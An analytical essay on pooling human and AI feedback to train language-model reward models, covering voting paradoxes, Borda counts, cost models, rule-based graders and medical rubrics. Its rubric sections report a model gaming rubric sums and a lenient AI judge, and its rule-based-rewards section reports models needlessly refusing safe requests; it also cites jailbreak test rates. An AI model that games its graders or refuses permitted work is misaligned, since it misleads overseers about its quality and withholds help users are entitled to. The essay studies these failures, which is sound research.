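Suppose three raters consider answer B, the cautious answer about taking ibuprofen with lisinopril. Under their guidelines, an answer is acceptable only if its claims are supported and the rules permit the assistant to give it. The first rater thinks B meets both requirements. The second thinks B's claims are supported but that it breaks a rule against medical advice. The third thinks the rules permit B, but she has noticed that the label does not support B's claim about occasional doses.

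| | Supported? | Permitted? | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second rater | Yes | No | No |
| Third rater | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority verdicts are inconsistent, even though each rater is consistent. If we keep score of the three raters as one speaker, that speaker accepts both grounds for B but rejects the conclusion that follows from them.

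List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this problem the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts. In one example, three judges must hold a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it. Two judges find a valid contract and two find a breach, but only one finds both. The defendant is therefore not liable if the court votes directly on liability, but he is liable if it votes on each ground separately and draws the conclusion from those results.

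When a conclusion depends on three grounds, a group can even reject it unanimously while a majority accepts each ground. List and Pettit imagine three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They should do so if the danger is serious, the device works and they can manage without the extra pay. Each employee rejects a different one of these grounds, so all three vote against the device, although two of the three accept each ground. Similarly, three raters could all reject an answer that most of them find helpful, most find truthful and most find harmless.

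### List and Pettit's theorem

The problem is not peculiar to majority voting. List and Pettit consider a group of at least two people who judge at least two separate claims, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim. Each person's judgments are complete (she accepts every claim or its denial), consistent, and deductively closed (she accepts whatever follows logically from what she accepts). List and Pettit prove that no method of combining such judgments can guarantee a group verdict with the same three qualities while meeting these conditions:

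- Universal domain: the method works for every possible combination of complete, consistent and deductively closed judgments.
- Anonymity: the result does not depend on which person holds which judgments.
- Systematicity: the group's verdict on a claim depends only on the members' verdicts on that claim, and in the same way for every claim.

A group can avoid the problem by giving up one of these requirements. Screening raters for agreement, as OpenAI did, relaxes universal domain because it narrows the range of judgments to combine. List and Pettit describe a case in which narrowing the range works. Suppose an odd number of people can stand in a line so that, on every question, those who say yes are all to one side of those who say no. The majority verdicts are then consistent, and the person in the middle agrees with all of them.

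OpenAI also had only one person label most comparisons. That rater has sole authority over the pair, so the method gives up anonymity. A court that votes on the contract and the breach but not on liability gives up systematicity. A group could also give up completeness by endorsing only what everyone accepts, but then the three raters would have no verdict on B. List and Pettit think such gaps would stop most groups from getting anything done, but a developer can leave disputed answers out of the training data.

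Pairwise rating does not reveal the contradiction, because raters report only their conclusions. Suppose the alternative to B is answer C, "I don't know whether they interact, so ask a pharmacist." The first rater chooses B and the other two choose C, so the developer records two votes to one against B. If a user asked why the assistant had withheld B, each of those two raters could give a reason, but the group could not, because a majority thought B had support and a majority thought the rules permitted it.

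Keeping the proportions instead of taking majorities also avoids the contradiction. Two thirds of the raters think B is supported, two thirds think it is permitted and one third think it is acceptable. These figures are consistent, and the contradiction arises only when someone turns each into a yes or a no. List and Pettit set degrees of confidence aside because they take judging to be accepting or rejecting. A score of one third is neither, so it doesn't commit the group to anything about B, although training on it will still make B more or less common.

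List and Pettit also describe groups that must take their earlier verdicts into account when they make new ones. A political party that promises lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June must consider both promises when it discusses other spending cuts in September. Its members can ask it to revise one of those promises. The raters in a training project have usually never met, and nobody asks them as a group to make their verdicts consistent.

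### How a reward model counts the votes

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) compares preference training to a hidden ballot box. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) work out which voting rule this training applies. "Hidden context" is their term for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or which criterion she used. They prove that, with hidden context, a reward model fitted by the Bradley–Terry formula ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. Here, an answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

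Suppose five raters compare A, B and C. Three have read the label and rank B first, C second and A last. The other two apply a rule against medical advice and don't check facts. They rank C first because it gives no advice about taking the medicines together, A second because it only states a supposed fact, and B last because it comes closest to telling the user how to take ibuprofen.

| Answer | Preferred to A by | Preferred to B by | Preferred to C by | Borda count |
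|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 40% | 0% | 20% |
| B | 60% | – | 60% | 60% |
| C | 100% | 40% | – | 70% |

C gets the highest reward, although three of the five raters prefer B to C. If A's reward is set at 0, the best-fitting rewards are about 1.24 for B and 1.55 for C. The formula then predicts that about 58% of raters would choose C over B, but only 40% do. None of the five raters has the resulting ranking of C, B, A.

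The reason is that the rewards that best fit the votes make each answer's average predicted share of wins equal its average actual share. For example, the formula predicts that B will win 78% of the time against A and 42% against C, which averages 60%, the same as its actual average. Raising an answer's reward raises its predicted average, so the order of the rewards has to follow the Borda counts. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces this relationship back through Bradley and Terry to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

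C beats B only because A is in the comparison. If the raters had compared just B and C, B would have won with 60%. Everyone prefers C to A, which raises C's average but is no reason to think C is better than B. C's lead also grows with the number of versions of A. If the raters saw three wordings of A and treated them alike, C's Borda count would rise to 85% while B's stayed at 60%. Halpern and colleagues consider this sensitivity to near-copies a particular danger for language models, which easily produce many paraphrases of one answer. Whether a speaker is entitled to the claims in B does not depend on how often a model produces A.

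Many developers first replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the reward model then follows a different rule, Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many pairwise contests they win. B wins two, C wins one and A wins none, so B now comes first, even though no rater's judgment has changed.

Raters can also gain from misreporting their preferences under the Borda count. If the three who favour B claimed to prefer A, which they know is false, to C, which honestly admits ignorance, C's count would fall to 40% and B would win with 60%. Few raters know enough about the other votes to try this, but the possibility shows how voting for a result differs from judging whether a claim has support.

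Even raters who sincerely disagree may not be disagreeing about which answer has the best support. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) attributes annotators' disagreements to how they prioritise conflicting principles. All five raters could agree that B has the best support and comes closest to medical advice, but disagree about which matters more. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) asks what a pooled target measures when several answers to a prompt are acceptable. If B and C are both acceptable, a lower reward for B does not mean anyone found a fault in it.

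*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that no way of combining different preferences is neutral between values. Learning each user's preferences separately would avoid some of these problems for matters such as tone and length. It would not help with A, because lisinopril and ibuprofen interact regardless of what the user prefers to hear.

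### Scores that show disagreement

The votes do not record how much an answer matters to each person, so pooling them can hurt a minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises applicants to American colleges. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on all the users' votes makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which is slightly more convenient for the majority and much worse for the students who need the money. The same could happen to a warning that matters only to patients with weak kidneys. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit of each answer from comparisons alone.

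Their proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. One version estimates an average and a spread, while another assigns probabilities to a fixed set of scores. A wide spread suggests that something hidden is dividing the raters. The researchers tested this on Anthropic's data without telling the model which comparisons were about helpfulness and which were about harmlessness. In the first version, the answers' text accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined, which showed that the method had detected the raters' different criteria.

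The researchers then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful reply. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful reply above a safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. The version with a fixed set of scores did worse at first, at 32.1%. When the researchers judged each reply by a score near the bottom of its range, the rate fell to 13.4%, and the model predicted raters' choices about helpfulness as accurately as before. A model trained on the harmlessness data alone had a rate of 3.7%, but it predicted choices about helpfulness no better than chance.

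A wide spread of scores does not show what the raters disagree about. B's scores might vary because some raters think the rules forbid medical advice, or because some have misread the label. Judging answers by their lowest plausible scores gives a small group of objectors a lot of power. This is useful if they have noticed a danger that everyone else missed, but it also lets a few mistaken raters block a well-supported answer.

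### Whether agreement could make an answer true

Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, give human feedback a much larger role. They point out that a model trained only on text has no senses, so its only contact with the world is through the people who supply its text and feedback. If someone replaced every "Apples are red" in the training data with "Apples are rainbow-colored", the model would probably come to accept the new sentence. They conclude that truth for such a model cannot be correspondence with facts, and they propose a consensus theory instead, in which people and models establish what is correct by interacting. On this theory, the correctness of a model's outputs rests on people's preference feedback and the reward model trained on it, and negative feedback acts as a sanction.

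This theory has trouble when raters disagree, because they have no consensus until someone chooses a way to combine their verdicts. The five raters' votes favour C under the Borda count and B under Copeland's rule. If the pooled verdict determined which answer was correct, a developer could change the correct answer by counting the same votes under a different rule.

Arai and Tsugawa count Brandom among the consensus theorists, but he denies that a community's verdict is final. Wu (2022), in *Robert Brandom on Semantics and the Objectivity of Conceptual Norms*, explains Brandom's contrast between "I–we" and "I–thou" accounts of how norms depend on other people. An I–we account measures each individual against the community, which it assumes cannot be wrong. Brandom objects that this treats a community as if it were a person who makes and assesses claims, and reduces norms to regularities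 in what the community does. He also objects that it privileges one point of view, when none should be privileged. Even if everyone agreed for all time that the universe will expand forever, they might be wrong because it contains matter that nobody has detected.

On the I–thou account, which Brandom defends, two people interpret each other and neither has the last word. Each distinguishes what the other thinks she is committed to from what she is really committed to, given the facts as the interpreter sees them. In one of Brandom's examples, a defence lawyer calls a witness trustworthy, but the prosecutor believes the witness is a pathological liar. The prosecutor can say that the lawyer claims, of a pathological liar, that he is trustworthy. The lawyer would never put it that way, but the prosecutor is describing what she has committed herself to if he is right about the witness. Similarly,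 a rater who has read the label can say that a colleague who approved A has declared a risky combination safe.

In *Brandom and the Pragmatist Quest for Semantic Objectivity*, Reinikainen compares this to keeping two sets of books on each speaker, one for the commitments she acknowledges and one for those she has actually undertaken. Scorekeepers may disagree about what belongs in the second set, but they all distinguish between taking something to be correct and its being correct, and they apply that distinction to one another.

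An average rating records how many raters hold an answer correct, but not whether it is correct. If 80% of raters approve A, one of them can later read the label and say "We were all wrong", but the average will stay at 80% until somebody votes again. A developer can notice the mistake by comparing the average with the label, but he is then another scorekeeper with his own reasons, and no longer treats the vote as what makes an answer correct.

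Arai and Tsugawa offer a partial reply. They suggest that people inside a practice follow its norms, while an outside observer can describe the same practice as a set of dispositions. This may help explain how norms can exist in a physical world. But the raters and users are the ones with the inside view, and averaging their verdicts does not create another participant who has it.

Brandom's account is also disputed. He holds that statuses exist only because people adopt attitudes, and Wu argues that this is incompatible with saying that everyone's attitudes might be mistaken. Reinikainen thinks Brandom's formal arguments show only that "correct" does not mean "accepted by me" or "accepted by everyone", which leaves open what does make a claim correct. Reinikainen finds an answer in Brandom's later view that the world itself has a conceptual structure. A critic of the consensus theory does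 not need to settle these disputes, because it is enough that all the raters could be wrong about lisinopril.

The consensus theory is more plausible for some other ratings, such as those of politeness. Reinikainen distinguishes norms that a whole community can get wrong from social norms that it cannot, such as those for greetings. If everyone in a community treats a phrase as a polite greeting, it is one. Raters from that community may therefore help set the standard they apply when they judge whether a reply is polite, though they cannot do so when they judge a claim about what ibuprofen does to blood pressure.

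### When pooling is justified

There is still a good argument for pooling judgments about facts. It goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose each rater has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their mistakes are independent. A majority of three raters will then be right 64.8% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. But if each rater has a 40% chance of being right, a majority of 101 will be right only about 2% of the time.

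Both of Condorcet's assumptions can fail when raters judge chatbot answers. Wen and colleagues' readers approved about two thirds of the trained model's wrong arguments. If every reader had that chance of approving each wrong argument, a majority of 101 readers would approve nearly all of them. Raters who all read the same confident sentence are also unlikely to make independent mistakes. When only one person labels each pair, as in most of OpenAI's data, there is no majority on any pair, and the reward model can only pool judgments across pairs it treats as similar.

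Coyne suggests that reasoning like Condorcet's can justify reducing votes about an objective fact to a single yes or no. This best suits narrow questions, such as whether the label supports a claim, answered by raters who have the label and can understand it. It works less well for overall verdicts. Suppose an answer is both supported and permitted, and each rater has an independent 70% chance of being right about each of these. She will accept the answer only 49% of the time, because she has to be right about both. Adding raters makes this worse, and a majority of 101 would accept it only about 42% of the time. If the same 101 people voted on the two questions separately, their majorities would almost certainly be right about both. When the answer is unsupported or forbidden, voting on the overall verdict doesn't cause this problem, because most raters would reject the answer.

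Another defence of pooling is that a fair procedure gives its result authority, whether or not the result is true. List and Pettit's *Aggregating sets of judgments* cites Kenneth May's 1952 proof that, when there are two options, majority voting is the only rule that meets a short list of attractive conditions, including equal weight for every vote. Coyne adds that majority rule can give even the losing side a reason to comply, particularly if there are other votes they might win.

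This defence works for questions of permission if the raters have the kind of authority Coyne describes, but not for questions of fact. May's proof also covers only two options. With three options, a developer who weighted every vote equally would still have to choose between the Borda count and Copeland's rule.

If the aim is to find out what a community thinks, Coyne recommends keeping the percentages, because the disagreement is part of what the developer wants to measure. If 60% of people find a joke offensive, a record labeled only as "offensive" leaves out the views of the other 40%.

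A rater who picks the better answer overall may be judging both what the evidence supports and what the assistant should be allowed to say. A panel of pharmacists would be qualified to judge only the evidence, and a random sample of the public would probably have authority only over what the assistant should be allowed to say.

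## Rubrics, rules and written principles in place of one overall rating

Suppose a developer asks pharmacists about the evidence and members of the public about what the assistant may say. If the developer merges the two sets of verdicts into one rating, the reward model cannot learn which requirement an answer failed. Several methods keep different kinds of fault separate for longer. They differ in what each verdict is about, who gives it, and when the developer combines the results.

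### Harm as a separate cost

In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers marked each answer as safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a full, well-organised reply should rank above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness.

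The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a separate cost model on the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. Training on the safety labels pushes the cost model's scores above zero for unsafe answers and below zero for safe ones. This gives the scores a fixed point that an ordinary reward model lacks, so they can show that both answers in a pair are unsafe, which a ranking cannot.

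Ideally, the language model would earn as much reward as possible without ever giving an answer that costs more than zero. Dai and colleagues found this hard to guarantee for every possible answer, so they limited the average instead:

maximise average reward, subject to average cost + d ≤ 0

Here d is a number the researchers choose to control how likely harmful answers are. Because the limit applies to the average cost, safe answers can make up for unsafe ones. If d is zero, nine answers with a cost of −1 offset one with a cost of 9. In training, the researchers subtract λ times the cost from the reward, raising λ when the average cost is above the limit and lowering it when the average is below. At any point in training, a helpful enough answer can still outweigh its cost. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists later methods with stronger constraints,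 including one that replaces the limit on the average with a high-confidence guarantee.

Crowdworkers agreed with one another more often when they judged helpfulness (69.0%) and safety (66.5%) separately than when they gave one overall preference (61.7%). Training on the overall preferences made the model more helpful but improved its harmlessness much less than Dai and colleagues' method did. After three rounds of that method, crowdworkers judged 2.45% of the model's answers harmful, down from 53.08% at the start. Some of that improvement probably came from new prompts that the researchers added after finding weaknesses in earlier versions.

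A cost verdict has deontic content because it attributes a fault, but that fault is harm rather than lack of support. Accurate instructions for poisoning someone are harmful but well supported, and an unfounded claim about the age of a castle may harm nobody. Answer A, that lisinopril and ibuprofen do not interact, has both faults, but the cost model would record only the harm.

### Yes-or-no rules and an AI grader

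In one OpenAI experiment, some annotators who ranked replies about self-harm favoured those that gave an American suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, responded by writing more specific rules and having a language model apply them. They broke a policy into yes-or-no statements, such as that a reply contains a short apology, refuses the request or criticises the user. The grader, a language model, estimated the probability that each statement was true of a reply. For each type of request, the researchers' rules determined which combinations were ideal, less good or unacceptable. The researchers then fitted weights to put replies in that order and added the result to an ordinary reward:

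total reward = reward from human rankings of helpfulness + weighted sum of the grader's estimates

DeepMind's Sparrow also combined preferences with rules at a late stage, but people judged whether it had broken the rules. OpenAI's method adds the preference and rule scores together, so a reply's helpfulness can still offset a broken rule, although the researchers chose weights that made this less likely.

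Researchers judged the replies without knowing which model had written each one. A model trained with human safety ratings gave no unsafe replies but refused 15.3% of the requests it should have answered. A model trained with rules gave unsafe replies 2.7% of the time and wrongly refused 3.0%. On a measure that balances the two kinds of error, the model trained with rules scored 97.1 and the one trained with human safety ratings scored 91.7. A third model, trained only on helpfulness ratings, scored 95.8, so the gap between the first two reflects the first model's excessive caution as well as the merits of the rules.

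An earlier version of that cautious model had refused every safe request in the evaluation. The instructions asked annotators to collect varied replies but did not specify how often to include a needless refusal. Only a third of the safe requests came with one, and the reward model's training data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The researchers had to add bad refusals by hand. Even if annotators had judged every reply correctly, the reward model would have had too few examples to learn the rule against needless refusals. A grader that checks each new reply for a needless refusal does not depend on the ratio of good to bad refusals in the training data.

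Most of the example statements concern what a reply may do and how it should do it. One covers whether the reply is complete and accurate, which would apply to A, but not whether anyone had grounds for the claim.

### A rubric for the lisinopril question

A rubric is a list of criteria, each worth some number of points. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write a rubric for each of about 20,000 medical questions, using a reference answer as a guide. Each criterion was classed as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. In one version, another language model judged whether an answer met each criterion, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. In another, this AI judge read the whole rubric, combined the criteria itself and gave a single mark.

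Clinicians wrote the criteria for OpenAI's HealthBench (2025). Gunjal and colleagues describe it as containing 5,000 medical conversations and about 48,000 criteria, which a language model applies. HealthBench is a test, but they also used 3,500 of its prompts for training and compared several sources of reward. The scores below are from the prompts they held out of training.

| What the AI judge had during training | Score |
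|---|---|
| The answer alone | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by clinicians | 34.8% |
| A rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The reference answer seems to have supplied much of the benefit. The test also uses rubrics, which may favour models trained on them. Because an AI judge gave the reward in every row, the comparison cannot show that rubrics work better than human preference ratings.

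A rubric for the question about lisinopril and ibuprofen could include the criteria in the next table. Answer B warns about regular use but claims that an occasional dose is usually tolerated. In answer C, the AI says it does not know and sends the user to a pharmacist. Answer D, which is new, opens by saying that the two medicines do not interact, then warns that regular ibuprofen can make lisinopril less effective and strain the kidneys, names the patients most at risk and advises asking a pharmacist.

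| Criterion | Points | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that regular ibuprofen can weaken lisinopril | +4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Warns of a risk to the kidneys | +3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Names the patients most at risk | +2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Advises asking a pharmacist or doctor | +2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Uses plain language | +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claims without support that occasional doses are tolerated | −2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
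| Denies that the medicines interact | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| Total | | −4 | 6 | 3 | 7 |

The columns record much more than a click would. B gets separate entries for its supported and unsupported claims, and the entry against A identifies the claim at fault. D's column even resembles Laurier's treatment of contradiction, in which a speaker keeps her entitlement to the supported warnings but loses it for the denial. But D has the highest total, so training on the totals would favour an answer that contradicts itself. A seven-point penalty for the contradiction would put B ahead, but D could make up the points if someone added enough other criteria.

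The same thing can happen with one of Gunjal and colleagues' own rubrics, for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 for safety. With the weights the researchers used in training, an answer that met the other six criteria but failed to recommend the safe dose would still earn 81% of the reward.

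### Sums and vetoes

Unlike *Rubrics as Rewards*, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests whether models learn to exploit such sums, using a small model trained on medical rubrics. The model's score on HealthBench's criteria for individual questions rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on a separate set of doctors' criteria, for whether the answer gets the decision right for the particular user, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in the text.

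The researchers could see the incentive before training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measuring how the reward changed. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Naming a specific item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points.

They then grouped the criteria, without changing the wording, so that an answer earned a group's points only if it met every criterion in the group. This recovered about a third of the loss. Their full method also adds a failure clause to each group, such as one against delaying urgent care, and an answer that violates the clause loses the group's points. The full method raised the score on the doctors' criteria to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. An answer can still make up for failing one group with points from another.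 AI judges gave all these scores, though practising clinicians had written the held-out criteria.

Offsetting does not seem to be a problem everywhere. Without a rubric, judges from two model families preferred the untrained model's answers in medicine but the trained models' answers in writing and dialogue. Clear formatting cannot make up for a wrong claim about a medicine in the way that a vivid ending may make up for a dull opening in a story.

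With a veto, an answer's strengths cannot make up for certain faults. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets the whole reward to zero if an answer to a question about an image fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. *CARE* (2026) cancels the reward if an answer breaks any of a designated set of constraints, and *V-Rubrics* (2026) withholds credit after a confirmed pitfall. *RUBAS* (2026) is less strict. Breaking a non-negotiable criterion lowers only the score for the dimension it belongs to, and other dimensions can offset the loss.

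If denying the interaction triggered a veto, D would score zero and B would win. The veto would also remove the credit for D's warnings, so D would score no better than A. In Yu and colleagues' training, the model learns by comparing the rewards of different answers to the same question. If the veto gives every answer zero, the model learns nothing about which came closest. Extending the veto to every unsupported claim would reject B for its opening words. A zero reward only makes an answer less likely, so a veto on rewards is weaker than a rule that stops the answer from reaching the user.

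### Whose verdict an AI judge gives

If an AI judge deducts five points from A, it may have found the fault itself or passed on somebody else's verdict. With a criterion as specific as "denies that the medicines interact", whoever wrote it does most of the judging. A pharmacist who writes that line and gives it minus five points has decided in advance that nobody is entitled to the denial. The judge only has to recognise that A contains it, much as workers in the dress-code experiment reported a short skirt and left a program to count the violation. The justification for the deduction depends on the pharmacist, as the listener's at the station depended on the traveller. If she were wrong about lisinopril, the deduction would no longer be justified.

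A broad principle leaves more for the judge to decide. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method of 2022, a language model compares replies using written principles, and the comparisons help train a reward model. The reward model combines the separate principles into one score, which is then used to train the assistant. Mu and colleagues object that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the AI too much discretion over what counts as harmful.

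In Coyne's analysis, the method mixes two sources of judgment. Designers extend their own preferences to new cases by choosing the principles. But the model learned how to apply words such as "harmful" from a vast amount of text, and its use of them may reflect the writers' moral thinking or the standards of their communities. So when the model judges a reply harmful under a vague principle, the verdict is partly the designers' and partly that of the text's writers, who never saw the principle.

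Anthropic's 2026 constitution gives reasons for its principles. These reasons could help a judge with cases that the writers had not considered. If a principle forbids medical advice because the assistant cannot examine the patient, a judge that considers the reason could treat quoting a drug label's warning differently from recommending a dose. Readers can also dispute a bad reason more easily than a bare instruction. But a judge given the reason may still not base its verdicts on it.

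People also cannot hold the grader to its verdicts as they hold one another to theirs. Mu and colleagues compared their grader's verdicts with labels they had given to 518 replies, then rewrote its prompts to correct mistakes. The largest grader they tested was right 93.6% of the time and the smallest 43.8%. When a grader wrongly marks a reply as insulting the user, the people who wrote the rule never made that accusation, and the researchers have to answer for the mistake and correct it.

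AI judges can also give credit that an answer has not earned. Yu and colleagues hid the image from their judge because a judge that saw it might work out the right answer and credit a reply that never stated it. A scorekeeper likewise has to separate what a speaker has claimed from what the scorekeeper knows. *MetaRubric* (2026) examines whether judges still credit an answer after researchers remove the evidence that a criterion requires, which is close to the test of grounds. A model may also learn to exploit a lenient judge during training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared a judge related to the one used in training with an unrelated judge. When the unrelated judge failed an answer on one of the doctors' criteria, the related judge passed it about a quarter of the time before training and nearly half the time afterward.

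### What people still judge

In *Safe RLHF*, people gave all the verdicts used to train the reward and cost models. Mu and colleagues kept human rankings for helpfulness and used the AI grader for safety. They recommend using both, because people can judge qualities that are hard to turn into rules, such as an essay's coherence. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, no person rated the answers during training, but the reference answers and clinicians' criteria could still reflect human judgment.

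Some newer methods check answers with ordinary programs wherever possible. Yu and colleagues at Huawei had a language model extract a value from an answer, such as a time, so that a program could compare it with the correct value. An AI judge handled criteria that no program could check. *RUBAS*, which concerns the safety of AI agents, uses programs for every criterion except whether the model refused.

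In 2026, Coyne still described human feedback as the dominant technique for this stage of training. He also noted that AI ratings cost much less and did about as well or better in early benchmark studies. Companies' experiments show that AI judges can replace human raters for particular tasks, but they don't show how much human rating goes into today's commercial chatbots.

### Splitting the rating and foreseeing faults

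Coyne mainly recommends that developers give each quality its own rating process, with suitable raters and instructions. Raters who judge facts should provide evidence, while those who judge whether a phrase is offensive should represent the community whose standards are in question. The company may reasonably choose its assistant's tone because it owns the product. Coyne would let a representative group decide whether the assistant should take a position on a political controversy. He also points out that even "helpful" covers several qualities, including correctness, coherence and length.

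This would let pharmacists judge A's claim without deciding how chatty the assistant should be. It would not determine how much weight each quality gets when they conflict. Coyne accepts this but replies that any single reward already contains such weights, whether or not anyone has stated them. Developers can also ask whether the designers, independent evidence or a representative group should settle the conflict. In the lisinopril rubric, the drug label is a reason to penalise A, but it does not help decide whether plain language deserves one point or three.

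A more serious difficulty is that people writing a rubric cannot foresee everything that would defeat a claim. If the user adds that she is seventy-five and takes a diuretic, B's remark about occasional doses becomes much riskier, but the rubric still deducts two points. A developer could write a new rubric for the new message, but it is harder to prepare for what an answer might contain. If B supported its warning about kidneys with an invented study, the rubric would still award three points for the warning, because no criterion mentions invented studies.

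Adding the criterion "makes no unsupported claims" would cover the invented study, but the AI judge would then have to decide what counts as support, which the specific criteria were meant to settle in advance. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the pitfalls from their rubrics left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. They suggest that useful pitfalls are hard to write because the writer has to anticipate how the model will go wrong. The medical rubrics in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had such a gap. No criterion forbade recommending a risky and unnecessary test, so an answer lost no points for adding one.

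A person rating the answer can look up the invented study even if nobody has told her to check. If she gives only an overall rating, she can lower it, but the developer will not learn why. A rubric with space for faults that its authors missed would let her record the problem, and the developer could then add a criterion for it.
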